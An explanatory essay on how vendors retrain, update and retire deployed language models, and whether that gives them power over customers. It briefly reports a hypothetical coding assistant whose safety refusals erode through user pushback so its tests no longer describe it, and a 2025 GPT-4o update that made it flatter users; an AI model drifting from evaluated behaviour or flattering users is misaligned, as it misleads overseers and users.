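# Centralized retraining and the power of AI vendors over deployed models

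## How deployed models change, and why that might give vendors power

Under centralized retraining, the vendor that trains an AI model and sells access to it also makes the lasting changes to the model and supplies the new version to all its users. Most large language models in use in 2026 are updated this way. A law firm or hospital that builds on such a model can give it instructions and documents, but a year of daily use does not change the model itself. Lasting improvement requires a new version, which usually comes from the vendor.

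Some researchers think centralized retraining gives AI vendors power. Few firms can afford to train leading models, and many organizations have come to rely on them. If only the vendor can change a model that others depend on, it may be able to dictate terms to them. This argument combines a technical fact about how models learn with an economic claim about who can afford to train them. It is hard to assess, largely because it is unclear how far the way models learn explains why so few firms can afford to train them.

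### Weights, training and use

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. It is a neural network, in which many simple units pass signals to one another in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit's signal affects the next. The weights start out random. Training software feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. As the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, "learning" in this field means adjusting the weights in this way.

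The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training refines the model with methods such as fine-tuning, a smaller training run on examples of a particular kind, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, content filters and web search, and releases the combined system. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

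A trained model draws its answer *y* from a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *x*, θ), where θ is the model's weights and *x* is the text it is given (the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents). Computing an answer reads the weights without changing them, so using the model changes only *x*, whereas training changes θ.

Suppose a lawyer corrects a chatbot that has misread a statute. The correction is part of *x* for the rest of that conversation, and the model will generally follow it. The next conversation starts with an empty *x* and the same θ, so the model can misread the statute again. Praise does not carry over either. A user cannot avoid this by continuing one conversation indefinitely, because the amount of text *x* can hold, known as the context window, is limited.

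*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes current practice as a sequence: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A frozen model's weights do not change while it is in use. Users' conversations can still affect later versions, since a vendor may collect feedback, fine-tune a new version on it, test that version and release it. But the lawyer's correction reaches the weights only if the vendor collects it, judges it worth learning and includes it in a training run. Here, "retraining" means any such run, large or small.

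The alternative is continual learning, in which a model makes lasting improvements from its own use, without a separate retraining run and without losing earlier skills. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could do this. Six months later, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) still described current language models as "largely static". Wilf-Townsend mentions one borderline case, the coding-assistant company Cursor, which updates its Tab model several times a day. The model still depends on the company to make each update.

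### Catastrophic forgetting and the cost of an update

Vendors would have good commercial reasons to sell a model that kept learning after deployment. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Each weight in a neural network contributes to many skills, so teaching the network something new tends to damage what it has already learned. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. According to Goemans and colleagues, catastrophic forgetting is the reason today's models stay static.

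O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained twenty invented facts into the weights of small open models from the Qwen3 family, one after another. One of the facts was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the twentieth fact, they asked about the first nineteen. The model answered 1 percent of the questions correctly when each round of training had only repeated the fact in two fixed formats, and 46 percent when each round had used 24 varied restatements and examples. When the researchers instead left the weights unchanged and put the relevant fact in the prompt, the model got 91 percent right, though under more lenient marking.

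Two further results complicate the picture of new knowledge wiping out old. How well a fact survived depended almost entirely on how the researchers trained the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had trained the fact itself. Some knowledge also remained when it seemed lost. When the model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept about 69 percent of the boost that training had given to the probability of the sentence stating that fact. These were models of four and eight billion parameters learning twenty sentences, so the percentages are weak evidence about a vendor's flagship model. The results do show that the damage depends heavily on the skill of whoever does the training.

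How well a model keeps its old skills through retraining also depends on what data the trainer has. The standard defense is replay, which mixes old training data with the new so that each run refreshes those skills. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, note that the original data is often inaccessible. The vendor that trained the model is much better placed to use replay than an outsider who has only the weights. Money alone does not close that gap, but better methods may close part of it. Han and colleagues report that a one-line change to the training procedure, which needs no old data, removed between 39 and 68 percent of the forgetting in the seven test setups where training stayed stable. The models they tested had up to 12 billion parameters.

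Forgetting affects safety as well as skill. What a model learns about refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nothing protects it from later learning. It gives the example of a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. Some of them push back when it refuses a request, often for legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations the assistant gradually becomes more willing to comply. The results of its pre-release tests then no longer describe how it behaves. Freezing a model avoids this because customers get the same model that evaluators tested, although each new version needs testing again. Vendors would therefore still have a safety reason to freeze models even if the forgetting problem were solved.

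"Updating a model" can mean training a new flagship, at hundreds of millions of dollars, or a modest training run that adjusts how an existing model handles tax questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers keeping large models current through repeated fine-tuning and access to outside databases, without repeating pre-training. Transformer's claim that developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material is therefore too strong. Whether only a few firms can provide an update depends on which kind a customer needs.

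Researchers disagree about how long the obstacle will last. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a much-praised method from Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

### Changing behavior without retraining

A customer who cannot change θ can still do a lot by changing *x*. The simplest method is a standing instruction that the software adds to the start of every conversation. Another is retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to *x*. This is how a model trained in January can answer questions about a law passed in March. "Memory" features work similarly. The software saves notes about the user in a separate database and adds them to *x* in later sessions.

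These methods can last as long as the customer keeps the instruction, document or note, and they are easy to undo. If a retrieved document is wrong, someone can delete it, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a bad lesson from the weights. Goemans and colleagues class such additions as "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from a better base model, and stress that they are cheap compared with pre-training. But everything has to fit in the context window, the model has to process it again each time, and accumulating notes does not easily give the model a new skill.

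Adapters sit in between. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained for one customer or task and added to an unchanged base model. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the trainer leaves an original block of weights *W*₀ as it is and learns two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the model calculates with

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*.

If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which O'Neill and colleagues used, *B* and *A* together contain about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. Transformer compares the memory an adapter needs to that of a short phone video, and says the technique works well for small adjustments but poorly for large changes in skill. Training an adapter is a form of fine-tuning, and therefore of retraining, but one that many customers can afford.

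### Who holds the weights

Whether a customer can retrain a model depends on where the weights are. A hosted model runs on machines that the vendor or its cloud partner controls. Customers exchange text with it over a network but never have the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and retrain.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: watch how people use it, limit how much they use it, cut off a particular user, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy. The paper presents this loss as a danger and argues for keeping the most capable systems hosted. A customer worried about dependence could read the same list as things a vendor can do to its customers.

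Some vendors combine open and proprietary approaches. According to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, since revised), Alibaba releases weights and also charges customers to run the models on its cloud. OpenAI keeps its flagship models proprietary but has published the weights of others. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, then in 2026 introduced Muse Spark, a model without downloadable weights. A customer that has built on an open-weight model keeps its copy but has no assurance that the next model will be open.

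An open-weight model's weights stay fixed during use, just as a hosted model's do. A copy on a hospital's own server does not learn from the doctors who consult it. But no vendor can alter or withdraw that copy, and the hospital may retrain it or hire someone to do so.

### The argument in seven steps

With these pieces in place, the case that centralized retraining gives vendors power can be set out as follows.

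1. Use does not change a deployed model's weights.
2. Users need lasting changes in what the model knows and does.
3. Only a few firms can make those changes.
4. So those firms decide what changes, when and for whom.
5. Customers cannot cheaply go elsewhere.
6. So the firms have power over their customers.
7. The firms would have less of this power if models could learn after deployment.

Step 4 describes update control, the power to decide what changes in a deployed model, when, and for whom. Step 5 describes switching cost, which is what a customer must spend or lose to move to another vendor. Step 6 describes leverage, the ability to make a customer accept terms it would refuse if it could easily leave. Step 6 depends on both earlier steps, because update control alone does not produce leverage. A restaurant, for example, has full control of its menu but very little power over its diners,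 because they can eat elsewhere.

The argument also depends on step 2 more than it first appears to. If instructions and retrieved documents meet most customers' needs, the changes that only a vendor can make matter less, and the rest of the argument is weaker.

The closest published statement of the argument is in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, a 2025 University of Pisa paper by Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues. They argue for more research on continual learning, which they hope can ease several problems, including centralization. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own tasks. Bell and colleagues write that "only a few giants of industry" can develop, maintain and update them at scale, and they warn of monopolization. They also describe today's models as fundamentally static and therefore in need of centralized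 retraining over time, which they see as a barrier to more open and democratic AI.

Bell and colleagues state step 1 outright, and the other accounts of current practice support it. They argue at some length for step 2, saying that models go stale as the world changes and that a model built for everyone serves specialists and individuals poorly. They support step 3 with the rising cost of training and a single citation. Their own discussion of fine-tuning weakens that step, since they describe fine-tuning as far cheaper than full retraining and possible on modest hardware. Their case supports only a narrower version of step 3, which covers heavy updates to the largest models. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, dispute even that version. They share the worry about a "power asymmetry" between developers and users, but they report retraining an open-weight model to a level competitive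 with recent frontier models for about $40 million in all, with a final run that cost under $450,000.

Bell and colleagues give less support for the later steps. They more or less assume step 4, that if few firms can update models, those firms control them. They offer no support for step 5, because they do not discuss how hard it is for a customer to leave. Evidence for that step has to come from other sources, such as the point in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that know-how built up around one model may not carry over to another. The harms they fear also differ from the one in step 6: biased data, the neglect of marginalized groups, and small research teams being shut out of the field. All of these could follow from concentration even if no vendor forced terms on a customer.

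On step 7, the paper states confidently that continual learning can address centralization, retraining costs and limited personalization. But it uses the term broadly, to include continual pre-training and continual fine-tuning. Both are retraining runs in the sense used here, and the paper concedes that continual pre-training is mainly a matter for industrial laboratories and cloud providers. The hope for decentralization rests on a third idea, in which many specialized models, each trained once, work together in combinations that change with the task. That might well loosen any one vendor's hold, because customers could swap one model for another, but every model's weights could stay frozen throughout. So the paper gives little direct support to the claim that learning from use would reduce vendors' power.

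Step 7 needs its own evidence in any case, because it is a causal claim about what would happen if one feature of the current situation changed. Steps 1 to 6 describe only the current situation, so step 7 can be false even if they are all true. Vendors' power might come mostly from something other than frozen weights, such as their control of the machines that run the models. A vendor could then sell models that learn from each customer without losing any power. Some writers go further and expect that models that learn on the job would concentrate power.

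Wilf-Townsend comes closer than Bell and colleagues to defending step 7 as it stands. He expects that models able to learn in use would move some control from the labs to their users, because users would make meaningful and permanent changes to the models themselves. His concern is legal liability, and he sees the shift as more a problem for regulators than a liberation for customers. He leaves open whether AI companies would keep a separate set of weights for each user on their own servers or the learning would take place on a computer the user controls. In the first case, the vendor could still switch off everything the customer's copy had learned.

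## What customers can adapt without the vendor

According to step 3 of the argument, only a few firms can make the lasting changes that users need. This is truer of some changes than others. A hospital that wants its chatbot to follow a new drug protocol needs a much smaller change than one that wants a model with better clinical judgment.

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogues 48 techniques for adapting a trained model and records what each one changes, what data it needs and how long its effects last. Most of what a customer might try falls under six methods, listed here from shallowest to deepest.

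| Method | What lasting change it makes | Who can do it | Main cost | Who can take it away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | Tone, format, procedure | Anyone | Processing the text with every request | Nobody, if the customer keeps the text |
| Retrieval | Access to new facts | Anyone with documents and search software | Keeping the collection accurate | Whoever runs the document store |
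| Stored memory | Notes on users and past work | Anyone, or the vendor as a feature | Storing, choosing and processing notes | Whoever runs the database |
| Adapter | A narrow skill or style | Holders of open weights; others if the vendor offers it | Tens to hundreds of labeled examples and a small training run | Whoever hosts the base model |
| Full fine-tuning | Deep specialization | Mostly firms with a training team and many chips | Thousands of examples or more, and a large training run | Whoever hosts the weights |
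| Training from scratch | Everything | A few well-funded laboratories | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Nobody, if the firm runs the model itself |

Afdideh and colleagues point out that training costs more as models get larger, but adding text does not. As leading models grow, the training methods in the lower rows of the table become harder for customers to use, while the text-based methods in the upper rows remain as accessible as before.

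### Changes in text

A customer can write a standing instruction in minutes and add a few worked examples of what it wants from the model. A customer that keeps this text in its own software can send it to any vendor's model. Some customers stored their prompts with OpenAI instead. On June 3, 2026, the company announced that it would shut down its reusable prompts service on November 30 and advised customers to move the text into their own code. The move was inconvenient, but customers could copy out everything they had made.

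Retrieval takes more work because someone has to collect the documents, keep them current and run the search software. But it works well for facts, which the small models in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment used more reliably from the prompt than from the weights. For stored memory, a customer can build its own system or use the vendor's, but if it uses the vendor's, it should check whether it can export the notes.

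Customers can do all of this with ordinary access to a model and no further permission from the vendor, so step 3 is false for new facts and house rules. It is more likely to hold for skills.

### Notes and practice

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel compares an AI that relies on written notes to a line of students learning the saxophone, none of whom has played before. Each student reads the notes left by earlier students, has one session, and adds what she learned. Patel argues that no notes they could write would let the next student play well at the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to go into a brain. He expects the same of many workplace skills, and he thinks models that could learn them on the job would tie customers more closely to vendors.

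The analogy somewhat understates how much notes can help. Patel's students start with nothing, while a language model already has a great deal of training relevant to most office jobs. It is more like a clarinetist learning the saxophone, who would benefit quite a lot from good notes.

Where notes fail, a customer can still fine-tune a model, in several layers if necessary, instead of waiting for one that learns on the job. A legal software company could train a general model for legal work and then make a version for each country's law. A large law firm could train its country's version further on its own files, and a department could specialize it again. Each round puts some experience into the weights, and prompts and retrieved documents supply the rest. The main objection is cost, because somebody has to prepare examples or exercises for every skill. That may be worthwhile for a firm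 with a thousand lawyers but is unlikely to be for a firm with two. General models also improve so quickly that a specialized version may be obsolete before it has paid for itself.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the preparation of training text. They had an open model with seven billion parameters write out the implications of a short passage. Software then trained an adapter on that text and tested the model with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. Over two rounds, the researchers reinforced whichever style of writing led to the best scores.

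Before any training, the model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly. Training on the raw passage raised the score only to 33.5 percent. Adding implications that the model wrote before reinforcement learning raised it to 39.7 percent, and using implications from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 instead raised it to 46.3 percent. After reinforcement learning, the small model's own implications produced a slightly higher score of 47.0 percent. Each trial of a piece of training material took 30 to 45 seconds. The two rounds of reinforcement learning needed about 500 trials, or four to six hours if run one after another, which is well within the means of a university or a mid-sized company.

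The same team found a much larger gap on abstract visual puzzles. They gave a one-billion-parameter model a few solved examples of each puzzle. With the examples only in its prompt, the model solved none of the test puzzles. When it instead chose how to train itself on the examples, 29 of 40 attempts succeeded. Training seems to have taught the model something the prompt could not, but the researchers had picked puzzles that it could solve after the right training. The model was also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might have learned more from the prompt. The method is also prone to catastrophic forgetting. When the researchers trained the model on one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell.

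### Measuring what text leaves out

A customer that sticks to text may still choose its prompts very well. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, separate the quality of those choices from the quality of the options. In their setup, a system has a menu of ready-made configurations, each of which pairs a prompt with a set of weights. Before every task it picks one, and it uses the results to pick better next time. The researchers compare its total loss, such as the number of failed tasks, with that of the best single pair used from the start. The difference, known as regret, splits into parts:

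*L* − *V*(all) = [*D* − *V*(menu)] + [*V*(menu) − *V*(all)] + [*L* − *D*].

*L* is the system's actual loss. *V*(all) and *V*(menu) are the losses of the best pair overall and the best pair on the system's own menu. *D* is the loss its choices would have had if each configuration had been in use from the beginning. The first bracket measures the loss from poor choices, and the second measures the loss from a poor menu. The last bracket measures the effects of switching, such as inheriting another configuration's half-finished code, and is zero when tasks are independent.

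The first two brackets grow at different rates. Suppose the system learns after each task how every option would have done. With *K* options and *T* independent tasks, a standard method of choosing keeps the expected value of the first bracket below √(*T* ln *K* / 2). For 10,000 tasks, that limit is about 95 failures with 6 options and 126 with 24. The second bracket can grow in proportion to *T*. If the longer menu includes a pair that fails two percentage points less often, using that pair prevents 200 failures over the same 10,000 tasks. Over enough tasks, the gain from a better option outweighs the added difficulty of choosing from a longer menu.

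Kim and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on Spider, a benchmark for turning plain-English questions into database queries. One menu had 6 configurations that varied only the text, another had 4 that varied only the weights, and a joint menu had 24 that varied both. The text-only system chose well from its menu but failed more often than the joint system, because its menu lacked the stronger configurations.

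The advantage of the joint menu over the weights-only menu is less certain. When the researchers cut every menu to four configurations, the two did about equally well. They had also prepared all the prompts and adapters in advance, so the experiment does not show how well better prompts might have done. It does support the idea that some improvements require someone to train the weights, and that a customer who can change only the text will miss them however carefully it chooses.

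### Fine-tuning a hosted model

A customer can fine-tune a hosted model only if the vendor offers fine-tuning. The customer uploads its examples, the vendor trains a version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version over the network. The customer keeps the examples but never receives the new weights.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning program, which let customers start training jobs themselves. On May 7, 2026, it notified developers and blocked organizations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On July 2 it also blocked new jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, and can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that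 the company wanted to save money and complained that the change hurt the main appeal of its services.

An insurer that has fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to sort claims, for example, will lose that model on January 14, 2027. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026, that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on that date, and fine-tuned versions follow the same schedule as their base models. The insurer can start new training jobs until January 6. By the time its model shuts down, the insurer cannot use the self-serve program to train a successor on any OpenAI model, including GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends.

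The insurer still has its training examples, its prompts and its records of how the old version performed. GPT-6 Luna may sort claims just as well with a long prompt, since a newer general model can outperform an older specialized one. In that case the insurer has lost some money and some weeks of testing. If the old version had a skill that the insurer cannot describe in text, the insurer has to start again with another supplier. OpenAI says some developers may arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but they have to negotiate this with its sales team.

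Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, offers customers a limited alternative. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) lists separate retirement dates for training and for fine-tuned models. Customers can train GPT-4.1 until Microsoft retires the base model, and their trained versions keep running for another year. For the older GPT-4o, Microsoft closed training to newcomers after March 31, 2026, and set March 31, 2027 as the end date for fine-tuned versions.

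This helps an insurer that originally trained its model with Microsoft. One that used OpenAI's platform would have to take its examples to Microsoft and retrain while training was still open. Either way, the insurer gets more time but still depends on a host that sets the end date.

### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, launched Tinker, a service that trains adapters for open-weight models on the company's machines. Several teams with different adapters can share one copy of the base model, which saves hardware (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By December 2025, customers could use Tinker to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

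In July 2026, Thinking Machines released its own base model, Inkling, under a permissive license. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* describes this as a bet that companies want AI they can customize rather than rent from a handful of leading labs. The company concedes that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog), but recommends it as a base for fine-tuning.

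Anyone may download Inkling, but few can run it at home because it has 975 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), the full version needs two terabytes of graphics memory, or eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen H200s. A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes and runs on half as many chips. Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters, fits on a single B300 when compressed.

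A customer can also rent the machines. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, offers a ready-made setup for Inkling-Small at $22 an hour. Running it continuously would cost about $193,000 a year, which is less than the cost of a small team of engineers but still far too much for a two-lawyer firm. The charge stops when the model is idle.

Customers who rent access to an open model still depend partly on the company that hosts it. Doubleword, which sells such access, withdrew the compressed Inkling on October 30, 2026, three and a half months after the model's release, according to its *Inkling-NVFP4* page. Its customers had to change their software, but unlike the insurer with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, they could look for another host for the same weights or rent machines and run the model themselves.

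Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned open models can beat the leading closed ones on narrow tasks. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling* (2026) reports that researchers working with the investment firm Bridgewater used Tinker to train an open model on specialized financial data. The model scored 84.7 percent on tests of financial reasoning, ahead of the best proprietary models, at less than a tenth of the cost. Thinking Machines has an obvious interest in that result, and a financial firm has better data for the purpose than most customers. Still, this is the kind of result one would expect if layered fine-tuning works.

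### Retraining every weight

If a change in skill is too large for an adapter, a firm has to retrain the whole model. Cursor, the coding-assistant company, did this with Composer 2, which it released in March 2026.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tested several base models and chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot with about a trillion parameters. Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code. It then trained the model on realistic programming problems, rewarding good solutions and adjusting all the weights.

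Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 percent on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the daily work of Cursor's engineers. Composer 2, which Cursor trained from Kimi K2.5, scored 61.3 percent, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cursor's training closed about nine tenths of the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4.

That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Cursor designed the test and trained the model for the same kind of work. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, Composer 2 closed about three quarters of the gap between Kimi and GPT-5.4 when Cursor ran all three models itself, but less than half of it on the scores those two models' makers had published. On SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5. Retraining made an open model nearly as good as the best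 closed ones at the work Cursor's customers do, but improved it much less at programming in general.

Few customers could copy the project. Cursor used graphics chips in three regions of the world and ran its practice problems on systems that manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. The project that Chen and colleagues describe in *Thomson* cost about $40 million in all. Customers in the European Union may also have legal duties. Afdideh and colleagues note that a company that fine-tunes another firm's model may count as its provider, and that European Commission guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used in the original training.

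Cursor also depended on other companies more than if it had simply downloaded the model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor did not name Kimi in its launch announcement. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), which said that Cursor used the model through a hosting firm, Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Even so, Cursor built the next version, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi K2.5 weights without needing Moonshot to update them.

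Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that the company was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computation. On August 14, 2026, Cursor (2026) confirmed that SpaceX had bought it, and stressed its new access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". Cursor, the company that had gone furthest in adapting someone else's open model, had become part of a vendor. One acquisition proves little, but it fits the narrower version of step 3, in which only a few firms can afford the heaviest training.

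### How far behind open models are

A customer that relies on open weights can adapt only models that others have published, so the quality of those models limits what it can achieve. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up slightly from three months in its earlier estimate. The difference in score was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

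The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity as of October 2026, and about seven months for a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

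Measuring the gap in months can understate it, because closed models keep improving in the meantime. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51, a level that a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The difference probably does not matter for sorting insurance claims, but it may immediately hurt a software company whose rivals all have the stronger model.

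Most of the strongest open models come from China. Moonshot makes Kimi, Z.ai makes GLM, and Alibaba and DeepSeek publish large models too. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE said in July 2026 that Chinese firms had dominated open-weight models for the past year and called Inkling the first Western alternative. Nvidia also publishes open models, called Nemotron. New releases are getting harder to run. The investor Tunguz notes that Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Inkling.

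Newcomers can still enter the market. Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch in less than nine months. But it had raised $2 billion before it released any product, and its last phase of training used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models. Axios points out that the company has not promised to publish the weights of its later models.

### How much of step 3 survives

Step 3 is too broad. Customers can add facts, rules and examples, which is most of what many of them need. They can also teach a model a narrow skill if they hold its weights and have good examples, and a mid-sized organization can afford to do this. Far fewer firms can retrain a whole model, but they have included companies that did not build the original.

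The argument that centralized retraining gives vendors power is much stronger for hosted models, because only the vendor or its cloud partner can change the weights. Customers cannot get even an adapter that costs a few hundred dollars to train unless the vendor offers the service. Few of them may mind while the general model keeps improving, but the vendor decides whether to keep improving it.

Step 3 also holds for improvements in general ability at the frontier. Only a handful of companies produce those, and neither adapters nor Cursor's kind of retraining can replace them. A customer that wants them immediately has to accept a closed vendor's terms, but one that can wait four to seven months has usually been able to get similar ability from an open model, as long as a well-funded developer has been willing to release one for free.

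## Who decides when a model changes or is retired

According to step 4 of the argument, the firms that can retrain a model also decide what changes, when and for whom. With a hosted model, whoever controls updates also decides whether the old version stays available. That decision can matter more than the other three, because a customer that dislikes a new version loses little as long as it can keep using the old one.

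Vendors decide more or less alone what goes into a new version. Customers have more say over timing, and many can put off a change for months. How long they can wait depends first on the name their software uses to call the model.

### Snapshots, aliases and routers

A customer's software sends requests to a hosted model through an API, the vendor's interface for other programs. Each request includes the name of either a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, or an alias, which the vendor can point at a different snapshot. According to Google's changelog, the alias gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Software that used the alias got a new model both times, even if nobody had changed its code.

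Customers can avoid this by fixing on a snapshot, or "pinning" it. In a 2023 blog post, quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI explained that it offers this option because a new version may do better on most measures but worse on some tasks. OpenAI also warns in its API reference that the same prompt may work differently after a move between snapshots. It classes such differences as backwards-compatible, meaning that they should not break existing software, but they could stop a law firm's contract-review prompt from working.

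How a vendor defines a breaking change can also affect who gets a warning. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it points a "latest" alias at a new version. In July 2026 it clarified that the promise applies to breaking changes, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of edits to Google's documentation. If Google uses the term as OpenAI does, customers may get no email when only the model's answers change.

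Anthropic also used to move its aliases to new snapshots, typically within a week of a release. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* recommended specific versions for production software. Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, even a model name without a date refers to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name.

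Vendors also decide which models customers can pin to a fixed version. In the forum thread *Feature Request*, researchers asked OpenAI for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's chat model so that its behavior would not change after they published results about it.

People who use ChatGPT itself have the least say. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, describe GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them, based partly on how hard the question seems. They note that this makes it hard to separate the model from the product around it. OpenAI can change the answers people get without changing the weights, by adjusting the router or how long a model thinks. It says in its release notes that it will continue to adjust thinking time. OpenAI can also replace the model itself, as it did with the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

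Pinning keeps the model the same, but the vendor can still change the software around it. In the API version dated October 21, 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting for every model. This setting controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers on earlier API versions can still use the setting with older models. But they can keep those models only until Anthropic retires them.

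### OpenAI's retirement schedule

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. On June 11, 2026, it gave customers six months' notice that the model would stop accepting API requests on December 11, 16 months after its release. Six months is the minimum notice for generally available models under OpenAI's stated policy. The minimum is three months for specialized variants, such as versions for programming, and preview models, which are early releases for testing, may get only two weeks.

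Even six months' notice can be awkward for customers. During the summer, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by mid-November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer that spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol can still switch to it, but it is already two versions behind. When OpenAI shut down the original GPT-4 snapshot in March 2026, it suggested moving to GPT-5 or GPT-4.1, and customers who followed that advice have to move again after less than ten months.

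OpenAI gave only half of the six months' notice it had promised for GPT-4.1. The announcement of October 14, 2026, which set the January shutdown, also covered GPT-4o and the "mini" version of each model. The six-month minimum was already in place during the summer, and none of the four models resembles the policy's examples of specialized variants, which require only three months' notice. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the schedule lists no reason. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had given six months' notice for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a specialized model.

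OpenAI may have chosen this date so that it could close its whole self-serve fine-tuning service at once. It stops accepting new training jobs on January 6, eight days before it retires the four models. A developer's list in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* suggests that these were the only models open to fine-tuning that would remain after the shutdowns already announced by July. Closing a service is not among the exceptions in OpenAI's policy.

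OpenAI can also rewrite the policy. The three-month category did not include image models in the summer, but it did by mid-November. On November 10, OpenAI gave three months' notice for gpt-image-2, whose snapshot was less than seven months old. Customers are still better off than in March 2023, when OpenAI gave three days' notice for its Codex programming models.

### Anthropic's and Google's rules

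Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It also lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, usually one year after release. Since December 2025, every Claude model with a fixed retirement date has had 60 to 62 days' notice. Anthropic announced Opus 3's retirement in June 2025, more than six months ahead. Requests to a retired model fail, but Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so a customer may be able to use a retired model there for a while.

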